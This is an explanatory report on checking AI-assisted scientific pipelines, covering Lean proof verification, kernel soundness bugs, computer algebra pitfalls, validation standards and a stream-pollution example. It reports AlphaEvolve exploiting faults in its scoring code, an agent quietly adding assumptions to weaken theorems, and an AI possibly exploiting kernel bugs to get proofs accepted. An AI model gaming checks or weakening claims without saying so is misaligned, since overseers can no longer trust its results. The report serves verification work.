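Incident records cover more systems than any of these projects, but their value depends on how they were collected. *Compound AI System Reliability* (Paul and Nandy, 2026) analyses 150 failures in systems with at least two interacting AI components. Of these, 97 came from the public issue trackers and incident reports of 12 open-source projects, and 53 came from anonymised company reports. Each failure had a documented cause and had either affected users or alerted on-call staff.

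These rules leave out errors that nobody noticed, and the catalogue does not count successful runs, so it cannot show how often such systems fail. Paul and Nandy class 51 per cent of the incidents as silent degradation, in which a system passes its routine checks but gives wrong output. The true share is probably higher, because silent errors are the most likely to go unrecorded. Silent errors took an average of 4.2 days to detect, compared with 12 minutes for crashes, and the 4.2-day figure excludes errors that were never found.

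Two parts that work separately can fail together. A company's document search used the same model to convert documents and users' questions into lists of numbers, so that it could match them. A scheduled update changed the model for the documents but not for the questions. The search still returned documents, but many were irrelevant, and a language model wrote fluent answers from them for nine days before a user complained. ECMWF had a similar problem when its improved weather analysis no longer matched the data used to train AIFS.

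Another incident cannot have happened as described. Paul and Nandy say that an equality test failed because a threshold changed from 0.85 to 0.85000000000000001 when it was passed between two programs. These are the same number in the standard 64-bit format that both programming languages use.

Paul and Nandy do not name a scientific tool in any of the incidents or break the incidents down by field, so it is unknown how many, if any, came from scientific computing. They also warn that failures in scientific computing may follow a different pattern. The catalogue supports checking the data that pass between components, but its percentages should not be applied to pipelines that contain physics solvers.

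## What checking by mathematics software establishes

Errors stay silent when nothing in a pipeline tests the answer, and mathematics software can supply some of the missing tests. Proof checkers, computer algebra systems and numerical scoring code can all accept or reject what a model proposes, but their acceptance means different things:

| Tool | What acceptance establishes | What can still be wrong |
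|---|---|---|
| Proof checker, such as Lean | The formal statement follows from the axioms used | The statement may not mean what its author intended |
| Computer algebra system, such as Mathematica | Two expressions are equal under the system's rewriting rules | The equality may fail at special values |
| Numerical scoring code | The code returned a certain number for this candidate | The number may not measure what the problem asks for |

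### How Lean checks a proof

Lean stores a finished proof as a proof term, a data structure that records every step from the axioms to the conclusion. A small program called the kernel checks each step against the rules of logic. People and language models usually write short commands rather than proof terms, and a body of code much larger than the kernel turns the commands into a term. If a bug in that code or a wrong guess by the language model puts a wrong step in the term, the kernel rejects it.

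*Lean*, by de Moura, who created the software, illustrates this with odd numbers. A number n is odd if some whole number k satisfies n = 2k + 1. To prove that 3 is odd, one need only supply k = 1. If one supplies k = 2 instead, the kernel rejects the proof, because 2 × 2 + 1 is 5. To prove that the square of any odd number is odd, one supplies 2k² + 2k as the required whole number, and the kernel checks the algebra that leads from (2k + 1)² to 2(2k² + 2k) + 1. The result covers every odd number, which no amount of numerical testing could do.

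Trust in the steps of a checked proof depends on the statement, the axioms and the kernel, not on who or what wrote the steps.

### Statements that say something else

Suppose a modeller wants a proof that a stream simulation never creates pollutant. The mass lost, which is the mass at the start minus the mass at the end, should never be negative. An agent measures both in whole grams and writes:

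```
theorem no_mass_created (start finish : ℕ) :
    start - finish ≥ 0 := Nat.zero_le _
```

Lean accepts this proof. The symbol ℕ stands for the natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on), and Lean's subtraction on them stops at zero, so 1,000 − 1,300 is 0. The theorem is therefore true of any two natural numbers, including those from a surrogate that turns 1 kilogram of chemical into 1.3 kilograms. The modeller meant "finish ≤ start", and proving that requires facts about the simulation.

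A mistranslation that makes the statement false is easier to catch. Fermat's Last Theorem says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers when n is at least 3. Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a Lean version that lets a, b and c be any natural numbers, including 0. This version is false because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts it as a well-formed statement, but it has no valid proof, and anyone who tries to write one will find the mistake.

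Long statements are hard to check by reading. The company Axiom has a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the building blocks of all finite groups. About 5,600 lines of code define the terms in its statement, and the Xena post's author had met nobody who claimed to have carefully checked one important set of these definitions. The post calls the proof's existence by far the best evidence that the statement is right. A proof is good evidence against errors that make a statement false, but little evidence against errors that make it too weak, as in the mass example.

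Agents can also weaken a theorem by adding assumptions. UW PLSE's *Autoformalizing Double Rounding* (2026) describes a researcher who noticed that an agent had added conditions to theorems from the researcher's own paper. The researcher asked the agent to prove that the original conditions implied the new ones, but it gave up after a while. When the researcher suggested a different lemma, the agent returned a counterexample.

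Two counts give some idea of how often the formal and informal statements differ. OpenAI released 290 theorems with Lean code in October 2026, and for about 38 of them (13 per cent) the code did not state the paper's main theorem, according to the Xena post. For example, one paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI had not said that the code covered every main theorem, so these are omissions rather than failed translations. The second count comes from *The Footprint Moved*, the website Artificial Wasteland's audit of its own pages, which found 13 statements that claimed more than the site's Lean files proved, although six kernels accepted all 26 files. Neither count measures how often a model fails when asked to translate a theorem.

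One remedy is to have a person write the formal statement before seeing the AI's version. A commenter on *redux stochastic natural latent implies deterministic* did this for a conjecture in probability. A short piece of connecting code then showed that the AI-assisted proof also established the commenter's version, so the result no longer depended on the AI's statement being correct.

### Two refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

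On 26 October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that a model had refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), and each released a Lean proof. ETH concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether n on-off switches can be set to meet every condition in a list, where each condition involves three switches. Trying all the settings takes 2ⁿ attempts. Under ETH, there is a constant c above zero such that every algorithm needs at least 2^(cn) steps, as Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) explains.

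OpenAI's paper gives an algorithm whose running time is, apart from less important factors:

2^O(n log log n / √(log n))

The theorem in its Lean file has (log log n)² in place of log log n, which makes it weaker. To refute ETH, the exponent divided by n has to shrink towards zero as n grows. Let L be the logarithm of n to base 2. Leaving out constant factors, the exponent divided by n is:

| L | In the paper: log₂L / √L | In the Lean file: (log₂L)² / √L |
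|---|---|---|
| 2¹⁰ | 0.31 | 3.1 |
| 2²⁰ | 0.020 | 0.39 |
| 2⁴⁰ | 0.00004 | 0.0015 |

The values in both columns go to zero, so the Lean theorem refutes ETH. The mismatch matters only to someone who wants to use the paper's faster running time.

Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026) describes how each company compared its Lean code with its paper. Anthropic used AI models to write the Lean proof, other instances of the same models to review it, and AI models again to compare it with the printed proof. The headline describes the comparison fairly but could mislead readers about the proof, because Lean's kernel checked the steps. Using the same model is a risk when checking the translation from paper to Lean, since two copies may misread a definition in the same way. Anthropic kept the file containing the statement short so that a person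 could read it, and states in its documentation that "no machine checks that this file says what the paper says."

For OpenAI's proof, Novaknown lists nobody who compared the formal statement with the paper. But by the day after the announcement, Szeider had examined the Lean statement and reported in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that it correctly expresses the intended result, with the weaker bound. A volunteer, Totó Busnello, also read both companies' formal statements but did not compare them with the papers. Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali posted simpler proofs within days, which is further support.

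The definition of running time left another gap. Both Lean proofs count steps on a theoretical machine, while the papers use a model of an ordinary computer. Carlos Toledo pointed this out on the day of the announcement and on 6 November reported machine-checked results connecting the two models, though some of the connecting steps are still in prose. Such steps can take a lot of work to formalise even when they look obvious. Computational Complexity's *Complexity and Lean* (2026) describes a program that runs a fast test several times on slightly altered inputs and reports whether any run succeeded. Anyone in the field can see that the program is fast, but proving it for a Turing machine in Lean is very complicated.

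A correct theorem about running time may also have no practical use. Szeider calculated that the algorithm behind the paper's main theorem tries every setting unless the problem has at least 2^131,071 variables and clauses. No computer could store a problem that large, so the proof refutes the hypothesis but doesn't give engineers a faster program.

### The theorem and the argument in the paper

Lean can accept a theorem even when the written proof beside it is wrong. In *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) asked ChatGPT to translate a faulty proof that p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative for x ≥ −1. The proof factors p(x) as (x − 1)(x + 1)². ChatGPT found the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and wrote a valid Lean proof. The kernel accepted the theorem, which is true, but the written proof was still wrong.

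Bastounis and colleagues found milder differences between the paper and the Lean code in OpenAI's proof that the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can "blow up", or produce infinite speeds. One lemma in the paper bounds the first m derivatives of a function using m + 4 derivatives of its input. The corresponding Lean theorem needs m + 5, so it is weaker. A bound on the effect of pressure also has a different form and proof in Lean. Bastounis and colleagues do not say that the paper's versions are wrong, and they accept that the Lean code shows the main theorem to be correct. But a mathematician who uses the paper's stronger lemma for another problem is relying on a result that no kernel has checked.

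Resolving every ambiguity in mathematical writing is provably harder than the halting problem, which no algorithm can solve in general. No automatic translator can therefore be perfect for all texts, but an expert can still check one short statement.

Formalising a paper can also improve it. In *A Lean formalisation of the disproof of Ramaekers's conjecture*, Tan (2026) worked without language models and found many errors and omissions in the original proof, all of which the Lean version corrects. If an AI repaired such errors without reporting them, the theorem would be equally valid, but the paper's readers would not learn of the mistakes.

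### Axioms and kernel bugs

Lean will accept any statement as an axiom if the author declares it to be one. Most Lean mathematics uses no more than three standard axioms, which NASA JPL's *Zero-Axiom Policy* lists by their Lean names:

- **propext:** logically equivalent statements are equal.
- **Quot.sound:** when a definition groups objects into classes, related objects belong to the same class.
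- **Classical.choice:** one can pick an element from any collection that is not empty.

Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* reports a proof that uses only these three axioms and contains no "sorry", the keyword that marks a missing piece of proof. Mintpath describes the repository *p-neq-np-lean* as a machine-verified proof that P ≠ NP, but it adds two axioms of its own. P versus NP is the open problem of whether every puzzle whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. Mintpath says that both axioms are classical results with published proofs, but Lean has shown at most that P ≠ NP follows from the axioms as Mintpath wrote them. If either is false in that form, the proof gives no support for P ≠ NP.

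Lean can print the axioms a theorem depends on, which makes this problem easy to detect. But the list can change between versions of Lean. In the Artificial Wasteland audit, a new release added Classical.choice to the lists for eight theorems whose meaning had not changed.

The kernel is also a program and can contain bugs. On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a claim about sequences of whole numbers. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) explains that the kernel failed to check one part of certain definitions. This made it possible to prove False, a statement from which every other statement follows. Lean's developers had a fix ready an hour after receiving a bug report.

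Checking proofs with a second, separately written kernel guards against such bugs. *Lean4Lean* (2026) describes one that can check all of Mathlib, Lean's main mathematics library, but takes 20 to 50 per cent longer than the official kernel. However, the false Collatz proof also passed a week-old copy of nanoda, the main independent kernel, because of an unrelated bug that nanoda's developers had already fixed. The Lean4Lean kernel had the same bug as the official one because its author had copied that part of the design. A second kernel therefore adds less protection if it shares code or design with the first, and users need current versions of both. An AI search for security faults later found more mistakes in the official kernel, and nanoda caught all of them.

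In September, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) reported another bug, which let stable versions of Lean up to 4.33.1 accept a very short false proof. Lean's developers have fixed that bug too. De Moura notes that the July bug could be triggered only by sending definitions directly to the kernel and skipping Lean's usual checks. Ordinary mistakes are unlikely to trigger such a bug, but an AI system trying to get a proof accepted might exploit it.

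Rechecking a proof can need a lot of computing. Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has 13 million lines. According to the Xena post, the check ran out of memory at first and succeeded only on a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

### Exceptions in computer algebra

A computer algebra system rewrites formulas using rules, many of which hold only for typical values. For example, the integral of xⁿ is xⁿ⁺¹/(n + 1) plus a constant, except when n = −1. In that case the formula divides by zero, and the correct integral is the natural logarithm of |x| plus a constant. Mathematica returns the general formula without the exception. SymPy, an algebra library for Python, returns both cases, but a language model might copy only the general formula into its program.

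The exception can cause a silent error in the stream example. Suppose the chemical breaks down at a rate that depends on its concentration:

dC/dt = −kCᵐ

Here C is the fraction of the chemical remaining, and m is the order of the reaction. An agent asks for a solution that covers any order. Solving the equation involves integrating C⁻ᵐ, and the general formula gives:

C = (1 − (1 − m)kt)^(1/(1 − m))

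The agent puts this into a program written in C, and a later part of the pipeline supplies m. With kt = 0.1, the results are:

| Order of reaction, m | Program's result | Correct result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.900 | 0.900 |
| 1 | 1.000 | 0.905 |
| 1.5 | 0.907 | 0.907 |
| 2 | 0.909 | 0.909 |

First-order decay, the most common case and the one in the original stream problem, is the exception. The exponent becomes 1/0, which standard computer arithmetic treats as infinity, and the C language defines 1 to the power of infinity as 1. The program would pass tests with the other three orders, but for first-order decay it reports that none of the chemical decays, however long it spends in the stream.

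Differentiating the integral to check it would not expose the problem either. The derivative is (n + 1)xⁿ/(n + 1), and an algebra system normally cancels the two factors of n + 1 without checking whether they are zero. The pipeline needs a separate test at each value where a denominator is zero, or a rule that stores the conditions with the formula.

A proof checker, by contrast, does not accept a general statement that has exceptions. Lean defines division by zero as 0, so at n = −1 the formula is 0 for every x and its derivative is 0 instead of 1/x. Lean therefore accepts the statement only with the condition n ≠ −1. The *Complexity and Lean* post describes a similar exception in a well-known proof that needs nᵏ2⁻ⁿ to be less than 1. For k = 2, this fails when n is 2, 3 or 4. Authors usually ignore such small cases on paper, but they have to handle them in Lean.

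Language models can also give an algebra system the wrong problem. Davis and Aaronson (2023) tested GPT-4 with access to Wolfram Alpha and a Python tool on 105 problems in mathematics and science. The tools improved its results considerably, but GPT-4 often failed to phrase problems in a way that produced useful answers. Newer models probably do this much better, but an algebra system, like a simulator, still solves only the problem it is given.

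An agent's high score does not show how much an algebra system contributed. *Physics Supernova* (Qiu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that averaged 23.5 out of 30 on the theory problems of the 2025 International Physics Olympiad, compared with 21.4 for the language model alone. The agent reached this score without Wolfram Alpha, which was an optional addition. Its tools were an image reader and a reviewer, both based on language models. Removing the reviewer reduced the average to 22.4, but a language model's review does not guarantee correct algebra.

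### How AlphaEvolve exploited its scoring code

AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, uses language models to write and revise programs that search for mathematical objects. Scoring code rates the results, and AlphaEvolve builds on the programs with the best scores. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano, Tao and Wagner applied AlphaEvolve to 67 problems and found that it sometimes exploited faults in the scoring instead of solving the problem.

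One cause was checking a condition only at selected points. Suppose a function must not be negative anywhere between 0 and 1, and the scoring code tests it at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. The function (x − 0.4)(x − 0.5) passes because it is zero at 0.4 and 0.5 and positive at the other test points, but it is negative between 0.4 and 0.5 (at 0.45 it is −0.0025).

Rounding tolerance was another weakness. On his blog, Terence Tao describes an AlphaEvolve search for polygons in which every corner is equally far from four other corners. The first scoring code counted distances as equal if they agreed to high precision. AlphaEvolve placed many corners in almost the same spot. If two corners are 10⁻¹² apart, their distances to any third corner differ by at most 10⁻¹², so a tolerance of 10⁻¹⁰, for example, would treat those distances as equal.

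A long search makes such faults much more likely to matter. If one candidate in 10,000 exploits a fault, a test of 20 candidates will probably miss the fault. A search through 10,000 independent candidates has a 63 per cent chance of finding at least one that exploits it, and AlphaEvolve then produces more like it because such candidates score well.

The researchers repaired the scoring by using exact or interval arithmetic and assuming the worst case wherever a value was uncertain. Interval arithmetic replaces each number with a lower and an upper bound, then calculates bounds on the result. For x between 0.4 and 0.5, the factor x − 0.4 lies between 0 and 0.1, and x − 0.5 lies between −0.1 and 0, so their product lies between −0.01 and 0. Because the lower bound is negative, the code cannot confirm that the function is never negative, and it rejects the function. Interval bounds are often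 wider than necessary, so this kind of scoring can also reject good candidates unless it divides the range into smaller pieces.

A similar approach worked for the moving sofa problem, which asks for the largest flat shape that can pass around a corner in a corridor. A scorer that checked the shape only at certain moments could accept one that cut through the wall at other times. The scorer used with AlphaEvolve therefore counted only the parts of the shape that provably stayed inside the corridor throughout. With this scoring, AlphaEvolve rediscovered Gerver's sofa, the largest known solution.

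A score computed with careful bounds can prove that an object has certain properties, but it does not prove that the object is the best possible.

### Why physics has no proof checker

A proof checker needs axioms, and scientists have no agreed set for the natural world. Cornelio, Ito and colleagues (2025), in *The Need for Verification in AI-Driven Scientific Discovery*, point out that even quantum mechanics and the theory of gravity are inconsistent with each other. Formal checking is more feasible within a single field. AI-Descartes, for example, fits formulas to data and then uses a theorem prover to test whether they follow from a stated background theory. A successful proof shows that a formula agrees with the theory, but the method works only for some kinds of problem, and the theory itself still needs experimental evidence.

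Lean confirmed that the Navier–Stokes equations can produce infinite speeds, but Scientific American notes that this is impossible in nature. The equations treat a fluid as continuous, while a real fluid consists of molecules. The theorem describes the equations correctly, and it also shows that they cannot describe a real fluid under some conditions.

Evidence for physical claims is often statistical as well. *Are We Ready for AI-Driven Discovery?* (Grosso, Mikuni and Heinrich, 2026) explains that particle physicists announce a discovery when measurements differ significantly from the distribution that existing theory predicts, which they often calculate from simulated data. A learned simulator may produce realistic individual collisions but get their frequencies wrong, which could create a false discovery or hide a real one. Physicists cannot detect this error from any single output, so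 they have to compare whole distributions after training.

Some partial substitutes for a proof checker do exist. One is to build a **conservation law** into the model. A Hamiltonian neural network learns an energy function H that depends on position q and momentum p, and moves the system according to:

dq/dt = ∂H/∂p and dp/dt = −∂H/∂q

The rate of change of H is (∂H/∂q)(dq/dt) + (∂H/∂p)(dp/dt). Substituting the two equations makes the terms cancel, so H stays constant whatever the network has learned. But H may differ from the true energy, which can change even while H stays constant, as Kang and colleagues showed for learned interatomic potentials.

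**Known results** provide another test. In February 2026, OpenAI announced that GPT-5.2 Pro had conjectured a formula for how certain particles scatter and that another OpenAI model had then proved it. According to a passage from the paper in the Zulip Chat Archive (2026), the researchers checked the formula by hand, using an established method for building such formulas from simpler ones, and confirmed that it satisfied several known identities. Since these identities were not evident from the formula, a wrong formula would have been unlikely to satisfy them all. These checks show that the formula agrees with the theory, but testing the theory itself requires experiments.

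**Interval arithmetic** can give a guaranteed range for a calculation when the inputs are uncertain. In the earlier example of a 1-kilogram spill, without decay, if the current is between 0.99 and 1.01 metres per second, the calculated concentration 1,100 metres downstream after 1,000 seconds is certain to be between 0.217 and 0.267 milligrams per litre, including any rounding error. The true concentration is certain to be in that range only if the equation includes every important process and the measured range contains the true speed of the current. Establishing either condition requires measurements in the stream.

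## Expert guidance on validating hybrid pipelines

Engineers had rules for comparing simulations with measurements long before simulations contained neural networks, and several expert bodies are now extending those rules to learned components. Their advice overlaps a good deal and is based mostly on experience and precedent. Little of it comes from trials comparing projects that followed the advice with projects that did not.

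### Separate conditions for each kind of test

Jakeman and colleagues, who work at a US national laboratory and three universities, adapted existing engineering standards to learned models used in simulation. They offer the result as a starting point for discussion, not a checklist. It has 16 recommendations in four components:

| Component | Recommendations |
|---|---|
| Problem definition | State the model's purpose and what is already known; define the conditions for each stage of testing and use; choose the outputs that matter; justify the model's structure |
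| Verification | Test the code on idealised problems; test its accuracy on realistic benchmarks |
| Validation | Calibrate in a way that gives probabilities; validate for the intended purpose; estimate the uncertainty of predictions |
| Continuous credibility building | Document the data, the processing of the data and the choice of network settings; measure sensitivity to random choices in training; test the software and make results reproducible; compare the model with alternatives; explain how it reaches its predictions |

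Jakeman and colleagues call the conditions for each stage a domain. Their example is the Humboldt Glacier in Greenland, where a network trained on a simplified ice-flow solver predicts the speed of the ice from its thickness and the friction beneath it. The stream has similar domains:

| Domain | Glacier | Stream |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | The whole state of an ice sheet in invented problems with known answers | A spill in a uniform channel, which has an exact formula |
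| Calibration | Surface speed under steady pre-industrial conditions | A dye release that the modeller uses to adjust the mixing |
| Validation | Movement of the grounding line, where the ice begins to float, early this century | Another dye release, at a different flow |
| Application | Change in the glacier's mass by 2100 | A chemical spill approaching the town |

From top to bottom, the physics usually becomes more complicated and the data scarcer. Nobody can measure the glacier's mass in 2100, so a model could pass every available test and still fail in use.

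Calibration also differs from training, which adjusts the network's weights until the network imitates the ice-flow solver. During calibration the weights stay fixed, and an input, the friction, is adjusted until the predicted speeds match those of the real glacier.

Verification is harder for a network than for a solver. Theory predicts how fast a solver's error should fall as its segments shrink, and a slower fall suggests a bug. Most networks have no known rate, and their training often stalls at an error far above rounding error. Jakeman and colleagues therefore suggest retraining the network with different samples and random seeds, then reporting how much its error varies. They also suggest generating data from a randomly chosen network and training a second network of the same design to reproduce it. The second network can represent the first exactly, so any remaining error comes from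 training or limited data.

The paper has better evidence that bad practice exists than that its recommendations help. It cites a review of 76 papers on learned methods for fluid equations, 79 per cent of which claimed to outperform standard methods on the basis of comparisons with weak ones. Jakeman and colleagues did not test whether following their 16 recommendations makes a model more reliable.

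### Parts first, then the whole

The National Academies' *Foundation Model Challenges* (2025) contains a committee's advice to the US Department of Energy. It mainly concerns foundation models, which are large networks trained on varied data for many uses, but the order of testing also suits hybrid pipelines:

1. Test each module alone against a written specification of its inputs and outputs, using extreme inputs as well as cases with trusted answers. Swap one module at a time and leave the rest unchanged.
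2. Run the model in a closed loop with the controller or optimiser that will use its output. Measure stability, broken limits and worst-case performance.
3. Move from trials with a detailed simulator to trials on the real control hardware, and then to shadow operation, in which the live system records the model's output without acting on it.
4. Give the model control only if it meets criteria set in advance. Keep a certified fallback controller ready for invalid inputs and missed deadlines.
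5. Qualify the system again after any change to the data, model, controller or operating range.

The committee would not require every stage for every use. Exploratory science might need only reproducible results and physical checks, whereas a system that controls a fusion reactor also needs guaranteed response times and a safe way to fail. If a model fails validation under some conditions, its owners can restrict it to other conditions or return it to shadow operation. The committee recommends foundation models for exploration and advice, but not for control until suitable standards exist. The National Academies report also recommends that the department give priority to combining these models with conventional solvers, partly because foundation models have not yet been shown to handle new geometries or changes such as the onset of turbulence.

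The case for testing modules in isolation rests on precedents. For example, researchers have tested learned turbulence closures on standard flows, such as flow along a channel, before putting them into climate models. This shows that the approach is feasible, but not that a closure that passes will behave well once it is in a climate model.

In the coupled climate experiments, offline scores did not reliably show which networks would crash, which is a reason for caution. The evidence is only indirect for standard flows, because those offline tests used stored atmospheric data. A standard flow could be a harder test if the closure runs inside a small solver, since the test is then online. But a small solver has no radiation scheme or polar winter, and a short run cannot reveal a drift that takes years. A closure that fails on a standard flow is not worth the computing time of a climate run,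 but one that passes still needs the coupled run, which the committee's second stage would require anyway.

NASA (2026), in its handbook for models and simulations, also recommends assessing each model before the linked whole, and documenting and testing the interfaces. Its example is a telescope that changes temperature. A thermal model calculates the temperatures, a structural model calculates how they bend the telescope, and an optical model calculates the image. The optical model also uses the temperatures directly, because heat changes how the lenses refract light. An error in temperature therefore affects the image both directly and through the structural model, and testing only one of these effects would miss the other.

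### What formal standards cover

The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) publishes widely used standards for checking simulations of solids, fluids and medical devices. ASME's *Verification, Validation, and Uncertainty Quantification Terminology in Computational Modeling and Simulation* (2022) reports that a balanced committee approved it under accredited procedures. Such standards reflect agreement among specialists, which is different from experimental evidence that they work.

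ASME has a separate committee for learned models, VVUQ 70. It held a public meeting in November 2022, and ASME's *In-Person Committee Meeting Schedule* lists another for May 2026. Joshua Kaizer of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission chairs ASME's subcommittee on AI and machine learning. His talk *Credibility Assessment Framework for Machine Learned Models, Revisited* proposes a way to assess learned models.

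NASA applies its general *Standard for Models and Simulations* (2024) to learned models, though the standard is binding only where a NASA directive cites it. Under the 2026 handbook, a learned surrogate used for critical decisions is subject to the same credibility and risk reviews as any other model. NASA points out that a surrogate inherits the assumptions and limits of the simulator it imitates and adds its own. The handbook asks for evidence that the training data are sufficient and include abnormal conditions. It also warns against data that are too clean, because a network trained on them may not handle noisy measurements.

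The handbook is less clear about agents that write input decks. It includes AI that produces simulation inputs among the uses reviewers should assess, which covers these agents. But it also says the standard may be less applicable to chatbots and other generative tools that do not predict how a real system behaves, and these agents fit that description too.

While developing the handbook, NASA tried its approach on four projects, including models of the Orion capsule landing in water and of a Mars lander's powered descent. These trials showed a need for guidance on coupled models. They took place before NASA added its advice on AI, so they support the general method more than its use with learned components.

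The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) takes a narrower approach in its November 2023 guidance on simulations of medical devices, which it explained in a webinar, FDA's *Assessing the Credibility of Computational Modeling and Simulation in Medical Device Submissions* (2024). The guidance covers models derived from physical or biological principles, including the parts of hybrid models that fit this description, but excludes stand-alone machine learning. A company with a learned closure inside a blood-flow solver could use the guidance for the solver, but would need another way to justify the closure.

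The FDA's nine steps start with a question about the real world, such as whether a metal implant will resist fatigue under the worst expected load. The company states how the model will help answer that question, then rates the risk by how much the decision depends on the model and how much harm a wrong decision could do. Higher risk calls for more rigorous evidence, and the company has to explain, both before and after collecting the evidence, why it is sufficient. The FDA based these steps on ASME's medical-device standard but allowed more kinds of evidence, because that standard was designed around controlled laboratory tests.

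The same reasoning applies outside medicine. A pollution forecast that staff read alongside water samples needs less evidence than one that closes the town's water intake automatically.

### Who accepts a tool's output

An agent may call a reliable tool and still be the only judge of whether the result answers the question. In *Autonomous Research Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) rank checks in eight tiers by how well passing a check shows that a claim is true and how hard it is for an agent to pass without being right. Proof checkers come first, followed by tests that run code, and then physical measurements and simulators. Human judgement is sixth, and a model's opinion of its own work is last. They conclude that most research agents rely on the lower tiers.

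The survey examined 24 systems in detail. Twenty released their code, but only nine released the random seeds or records of runs that others would need to reproduce a result. Nine systems used their results to choose the next step. An outside measurement determined that choice in only one of these, a materials system called CAMEO, which predates language-model agents.

These counts are approximate because one person classified the systems, and a second person, working from abstracts alone, agreed on the level of autonomy for only five of ten. Most of the systems do machine-learning research rather than physics.

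The ranking places simulators too high, because a simulator assumes its equations and so can't show that they are wrong, as a measurement can. Ding and colleagues partly address this by grading each claim separately. For the stream, that would mean one grade each for solving the equations, matching the request and predicting what reaches the town.

Ding and colleagues rank a surrogate's confidence in its own output well below a test that runs code. That confidence reflects how often the surrogate was right on cases like its training data, so it can be high even when the surrogate is wrong on an unfamiliar case.

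*Best Practices for Scientific AI Workflows*, by Britton, Cappello and colleagues, describes one system that uses a signal of this kind. It is a draft from the US Department of Energy, first released in 2026, and uses about 143 survey responses from across the department, collected after more detailed work with about a dozen teams. Generative AI wrote the first version of large parts of the draft, and the team preparing it is still reviewing those parts for accuracy.

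The system screens materials with a learned interatomic potential that has several output branches, each trained on different data. A small network weights the branches according to the material's chemical composition. If one branch gets most of the weight, the system accepts the prediction. If the weight is spread out, the system can send the material for a quantum calculation. This check takes very little compute, but it depends only on composition, so a familiar compound with its atoms in an unfamiliar arrangement would get the same weights as an ordinary crystal of that compound.

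Other advice in the draft would help close this gap. Britton and colleagues recommend regularly checking promising, uncertain and varied candidates with the full simulator, because an optimiser tends to find the places where a surrogate's predictions are too favourable. For critical work, they prefer using AI to speed up a trusted solver rather than replace it.

Some of the draft's advice comes from tests. A power-grid team compared three ways to train neural networks that plan the flow of electricity. One method adjusted the penalties for breaking physical limits as training progressed. It gave the fewest violations, especially when the grid's layout changed, and was about as accurate as ordinary training. The team recommends reporting the worst few per cent of violations under each operating condition, because an average can hide them.

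The draft also lists its editors' open questions, including whether anyone has documented a purely data-driven model that scored well on standard measures but failed physical checks. The potentials that predicted forces accurately but did not conserve energy are one example.

### Testing the stream pipeline

The shared advice is to define the question, test the parts on problems with known answers, test them together, compare the whole pipeline's output with independent measurements, and test again after changes. An example pipeline has four stages. A learned model estimates the speed of the current from rainfall and river levels, an agent writes the input deck, a solver with a learned closure computes the concentrations, and the agent reports the peak concentration at a town 1,000 metres downstream.

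A spill has released 1 kilogram of a chemical, and the town must decide whether to keep its water intake open. Its engineers decide in advance to keep it open only if the chance of the peak concentration exceeding 0.5 milligrams per litre is below 1 per cent. They also list the flows they intend to use the pipeline for.

**The solver.** The engineers replace the closure with a fixed D and test the solver on a manufactured solution, which starts with an answer and works back to a problem. They might choose a wave moving along the stream:

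C*(x,t) = 2 + sin(kx − ωt)

This does not satisfy the pollutant equation, but it does if they add the following source to the right-hand side:

S = (uk − ω) cos(kx − ωt) + Dk² sin(kx − ωt) + μ(2 + sin(kx − ωt))

They run the solver with this source and compare the result with C*. Halving the segment length and the time step should cut the error to about a quarter. If the error stops shrinking, the code is probably solving a different equation, perhaps one with the wrong sign on the decay term. Letting μ vary along the stream also exposes splitting errors that would not appear in a uniform channel.

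The engineers have no exact answer for the real spill, so they estimate the numerical error by comparing two runs. Suppose the peak is 0.349 with one segment length and time step, and 0.358 with both halved. If halving both cuts the error to a quarter, the finer run's error is about a third of the difference, or 0.003. Adding this to the finer run's result gives a corrected peak of 0.361. This method is called Richardson extrapolation.

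To test the closure, the engineers generate data from a known mixing law, train several versions on different samples and seeds, and see how well each recovers the law. They then run each version inside the solver for longer than any planned forecast, starting with a uniform channel. They also change the segment length, because a closure trained on 10-metre segments may behave differently with 5-metre ones.

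To test the agent, the engineers give it requests for which they already have correct input decks, and ordinary code compares every setting. If 60 independent requests produce no errors, the true error rate could still, at 95 per cent confidence, be as high as about 5 per cent. Showing that it is below 1 per cent would take about 300 error-free requests. Even a rare error can go unnoticed, so in every live run the code should also compare the deck with the request and the reported peak with the output file.

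The engineers calibrate the pipeline using a dye release at low flow, then validate it by releasing 1 kilogram of dye at a higher flow. The dye does not decay. The pipeline predicts a peak of 0.40 milligrams per litre, but the sensors record a peak of 0.30.

The standard deviations contributing to the uncertainty of this comparison are 0.04 from the closure, 0.02 from the measured flow, 0.004 from the solver and 0.02 from the sensors. The square root of the sum of their squares is 0.05. The difference is twice that, and a difference at least that large would happen by chance only about one time in 20.

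The full record of concentration over time can show the cause, which the peak alone does not. Multiplying the concentration by the water flow and adding up the results gives the mass of dye that passed the sensors. If about 1 kilogram passed in a cloud wider than predicted, the closure mixes too little, and D should be about 8.9 instead of 5. If only 0.75 kilograms passed in a cloud of the predicted width, the stream is losing dye, perhaps to the sediment.

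Once the engineers use this release to correct the pipeline, the release becomes calibration data, and they need another one for validation. The dye does not decay, so none of these releases tests the forecast's decay rate, which depends on separate measurements of the chemical.

### Carrying uncertainty across the interfaces

Suppose a new release agrees with the pipeline and supports a D of 5. For the chemical spill, the peak at the town is approximately:

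C_peak = m / (A√(4πDx/u)) × exp(−μx/u)

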